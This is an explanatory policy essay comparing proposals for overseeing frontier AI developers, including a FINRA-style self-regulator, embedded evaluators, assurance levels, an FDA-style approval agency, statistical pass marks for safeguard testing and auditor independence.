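### A self-regulator for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body to test advanced models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by September. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's chairman, Director of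 National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

A body of this kind could pay salaries that CAISI can't match and revise its tests without waiting for Congress. It could also write the standards that auditors lack. But the largest developers could write rules that suit themselves, or that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. American accountants largely policed themselves until Congress created the PCAOB in response to the frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

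Hassabis's supporters can reply that FINRA is more than a trade association. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, the SEC approves FINRA's rules, and FINRA can fine or expel a member. Expulsion can end a broker's business. An AI body that developers joined by choice could not threaten them this way, since a company that disliked a result could resign and keep selling its model. The comparison with FINRA therefore works only if Congress makes membership compulsory and gives a public agency power over the rules.

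### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has similarly suggested "employee-like access" for teams that check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Embedded evaluators could see what a tester with a few weeks' access would miss, such as how staff use a model before its release or whether managers ignored an earlier warning.

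Access alone would not make a company act on what the evaluators found. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she listed were measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix deficiencies. Evaluators who spend years among a developer's staff may also start to see problems as the staff do. Bank supervisors, who station examiners inside some of the largest banks, rotate them partly for this reason.

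Neither objection is a reason to keep evaluators out. Congress could add Bogen's tools to the same law, and a public body could choose, pay and rotate the evaluators. Without those additions, the evaluators would face the same problem as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors.

Elon Musk has suggested that developers, including several Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the skill and a strong motive to find flaws, but also a motive to exaggerate them and to learn trade secrets.

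Compulsory government review has made less progress. In September, Senate opponents blocked a bill that would have required federal review. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

### Independent assessors for the classified tests

Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors to check the National Security Agency's (NSA) classified tests under Executive Order 14409. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud services, in which outside assessors check a service's security before an agency authorises its use.

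Liu says these centres have an advantage because they already work with the agencies that run the classified tests. Those ties are also a weakness, because a centre that depends on Defense Department contracts may hesitate to contradict the NSA, which is part of that department. Still, a second team can catch a technical mistake even if it would struggle to resist political pressure.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to a covered model. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does. A regional hospital or electricity company could then check whether it qualifies, instead of relying on a developer to nominate it. But neither change would give the public an audit, because the assessors' work would stay classified and cover only cyber capabilities.

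### Levels of assurance

An audit can take three weeks or continue all year, and customers can't tell which from the word "audited". *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues and published by the nonprofit AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. The lowest covers time-limited audits of particular systems, and the highest involves continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a starting point for frontier developers in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

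Accountants make a similar distinction. They give "reasonable assurance" on a company's yearly accounts but usually only "limited assurance" when they review its quarterly figures, because a review involves much less checking.

Customers could easily mistake the levels for safety grades. A level describes how thoroughly the auditor looked, so even a thorough audit can find that a product is dangerous. A company could also advertise its level and say little about the audit's conclusion. Auditors can reduce this risk by always stating the level and conclusion together, for example "level 1, no material exceptions" or "level 2, safeguards did not meet the developer's own standard".

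The levels would also help to show how much assurance government tests can provide. A few weeks of tests on one unreleased model may give an auditor good evidence for the lowest level, but they reveal little about the developer's internal controls or whether it repeats the tests after an update.

### An approval agency

An approval agency would change the developers' position the most, because they could not release a model without its permission. Some in the industry have supported the idea. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Anthropic has also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

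Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examined the idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). By approval regulation, they mean a system in which a company must carry out a minimum of experiments, and the government bases its permission at least partly on the results. They found four ways in which frontier AI fits this system badly:

- **The product is hard to define.** A pill has a fixed formula, but a model can have new instructions, tools and safeguards every month.
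- **Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms.** A drug trial can estimate how many patients in a thousand will have a stroke. No trial can estimate how often a new kind of model will help to start an epidemic.
- **The harm can spread.** A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, but a cyberattack carried out with a model hurts people who have never used it, and thieves can copy the model.
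- **Many companies share the work.** One may train the model, another may adapt it, and a third may sell the finished product to hospitals.

Timing is also a difficulty. If a ten-month review like the FDA's had begun when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it would have continued until April 2027, but Anthropic had already moved on to version 5.1 by September 2026.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that approval would be a poor fit if legislators simply copied it, but they think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the problems. CAISI and UK AISI are producing such tests, so the voluntary agreements may be useful preparation for a law, even though their supporters don't want one. An agency could also start with a narrow question, such as whether a model's safeguards against biological misuse meet a minimum standard, instead of trying to approve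 everything the model might do.

The current administration is unlikely to create a new regulator. Its proposed policy framework would promote innovation "without new regulatory bodies", according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

### Who would set the pass mark?

All of these proposals need a standard, which measurement alone can't supply. Suppose a standard allowed a known type of attack to get past a model's safeguards at most 1% of the time. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance that *n* independent attempts would all fail would be 0.99^*n*, which first drops below 5% at 299 attempts. A tester would therefore need 299 failed attacks in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%.

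The arithmetic is easy, but the result covers only that type of attack and doesn't apply if a criminal finds a better one. It may make more sense to measure effort, for example by requiring that skilled testers fail to find a universal jailbreak in 200 hours. But someone still has to choose 200 instead of 20 or 2,000, and that choice depends on how much risk the public should accept in return for a useful product.

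Other fields made such choices without waiting for perfect science. Accountants have no exact figure for a "material" error, and FDA reviewers use judgement when they decide whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. But in both fields, a public body has the authority to choose a test and revise it. A standard can also avoid a single pass mark. In the Federal Reserve's stress test, banks with worse results must hold larger capital buffers, and an AI regulator could require stronger safeguards as a model's measured capabilities rise.

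In the meantime, auditors can check whether a developer's claims are true. If a developer tells customers that its safeguards block 99% of one kind of attack, an auditor can test that claim before anyone agrees on whether 99% is enough. But a developer can make such an audit easier to pass by claiming very little.

### Too few independent auditors

Six large companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but few people are ready to do the work. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job. Teams that include both are the natural solution. The American accountants' institute and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, have announced a joint service that combines an examination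 of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents.

CAISI and UK AISI could train auditors, publish test methods and check the auditors' results. They could hardly do all the audits themselves, especially on CAISI's budget.

A shortage of qualified auditors also makes independence harder. Many of the best candidates have worked for a developer, hope to work for one, or own shares in one. Assigning auditors centrally could help, since auditors in the Gujarat experiment became more honest once factories stopped choosing and paying them. A fee on developers, like the one listed companies pay for the PCAOB, could fund this. But random assignment does little good if only two firms are qualified and one of them helped to build the safeguards, so governments would first need to increase the number of auditors. High fees could also hurt smaller developers, which Desai warns may be unable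 to afford an audit.

### Products that change every week

The joint service includes new technical tests every quarter. If a product changes every week, these tests cover roughly one version in 13. More frequent tests would help, but a different kind of audit might help more.

A company's bank balance also changes every day, but financial auditors examine a finished period and check whether the company's controls worked during it. An AI auditor could likewise check whether a developer ran the required safety tests before each update.

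Suppose a developer released 52 updates in a year and skipped the tests for four of them. An auditor who examined 10 updates at random would have a 41% chance of missing all four. If the auditor examined 25, the chance would fall to about 6%. Developers usually keep electronic records of their releases, so an auditor might be able to check all 52.

One weakness of this approach is that a company can faithfully run a useless test 52 times. Government testers could address this by attacking a few of the versions themselves and comparing their results with the developer's. Borrowing from the FDA's change control plans, a developer could also agree in advance which updates are routine, which need a new outside test, and what results would stop a release. An audit opinion would then remain valid only while the company stayed within the plan.

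### Would compulsion make developers less open?

A serious objection to compulsory testing is that it might make companies less open, which would make the tests worse. In 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased safeguards and unprotected models, and met with it weekly. A company that expected a fine might instead send only what the law required, through its lawyers, and write fewer frank documents about its weaknesses.

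But other industries have combined legal powers with candour. Bank supervision does this by keeping information confidential and protecting privileged documents. In American aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator waives the penalty for many accidental violations if the pilot reported them within ten days.

Congress could divide AI testing in a similar way. CAISI would continue its exploratory work in confidence, while another body conducted mandatory audits with a defined scope. The law could require CAISI to alert that body only if CAISI found a severe problem and the developer didn't fix it by a set deadline. Developers might still become more guarded, but they would know in advance which findings could lead to action.

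Voluntary access isn't dependable either, as UK AISI found with Claude Mythos 5.1. Europe's new powers may eventually show whether developers cooperate less when a regulator can demand access, but nobody has good evidence yet about AI companies in particular.

### Could a test be mistaken for an endorsement?

UK AISI states in its founding documents that it doesn't declare systems safe, but few customers read them. Customers are more likely to see a developer's announcement that government experts tested the product, such as Anthropic's account of CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards.

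Private audits carry the same risk. Desai warns that customers may mistake a narrow assessment for a broader endorsement. For example, an auditor might examine only a chatbot's protection against hacking requests, and a school could take the favourable report to mean the chatbot is suitable for children.

US securities law requires the prospectus for a new share issue to state that the SEC has not approved the shares or judged the document's accuracy. A testing agreement could require a similar notice whenever a developer mentions a government test, along with the version tested, the date and the subjects left out. The tester would also need the right to publish a correction, because otherwise the developer would control the only public account of the test.

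### The case for staying voluntary

Voluntary testing began without a new law, continued under a new president, and led to repairs that protected users of ChatGPT and Claude. Testers can also change their methods as soon as they learn something. Legislators are much slower, so a detailed statute could become obsolete. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier House report on AI.

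Some people outside the industry also see merit in the voluntary approach. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety.

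Trump argues that companies have enough at stake to behave well. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They're really going to be policing each other." This is persuasive for faults that customers notice, because a chatbot that leaks passwords will lose business, but much less so when the harm falls on other people. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital, the patients can't punish the developer by cancelling a subscription. A developer that delays a release to protect such people may also lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

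The voluntary approach is therefore more convincing for research and early testing than for deciding what happens after a serious finding. But a developer can still make binding promises by contract, without waiting for Congress. A bank that buys an AI service could insist on a yearly independent audit, notice of any serious finding within five days, and a right to suspend payment until the developer fixes the problem. Federal agencies could ask for the same terms. A bad test result would then have consequences for the developer, at least with customers large enough to demand these terms.
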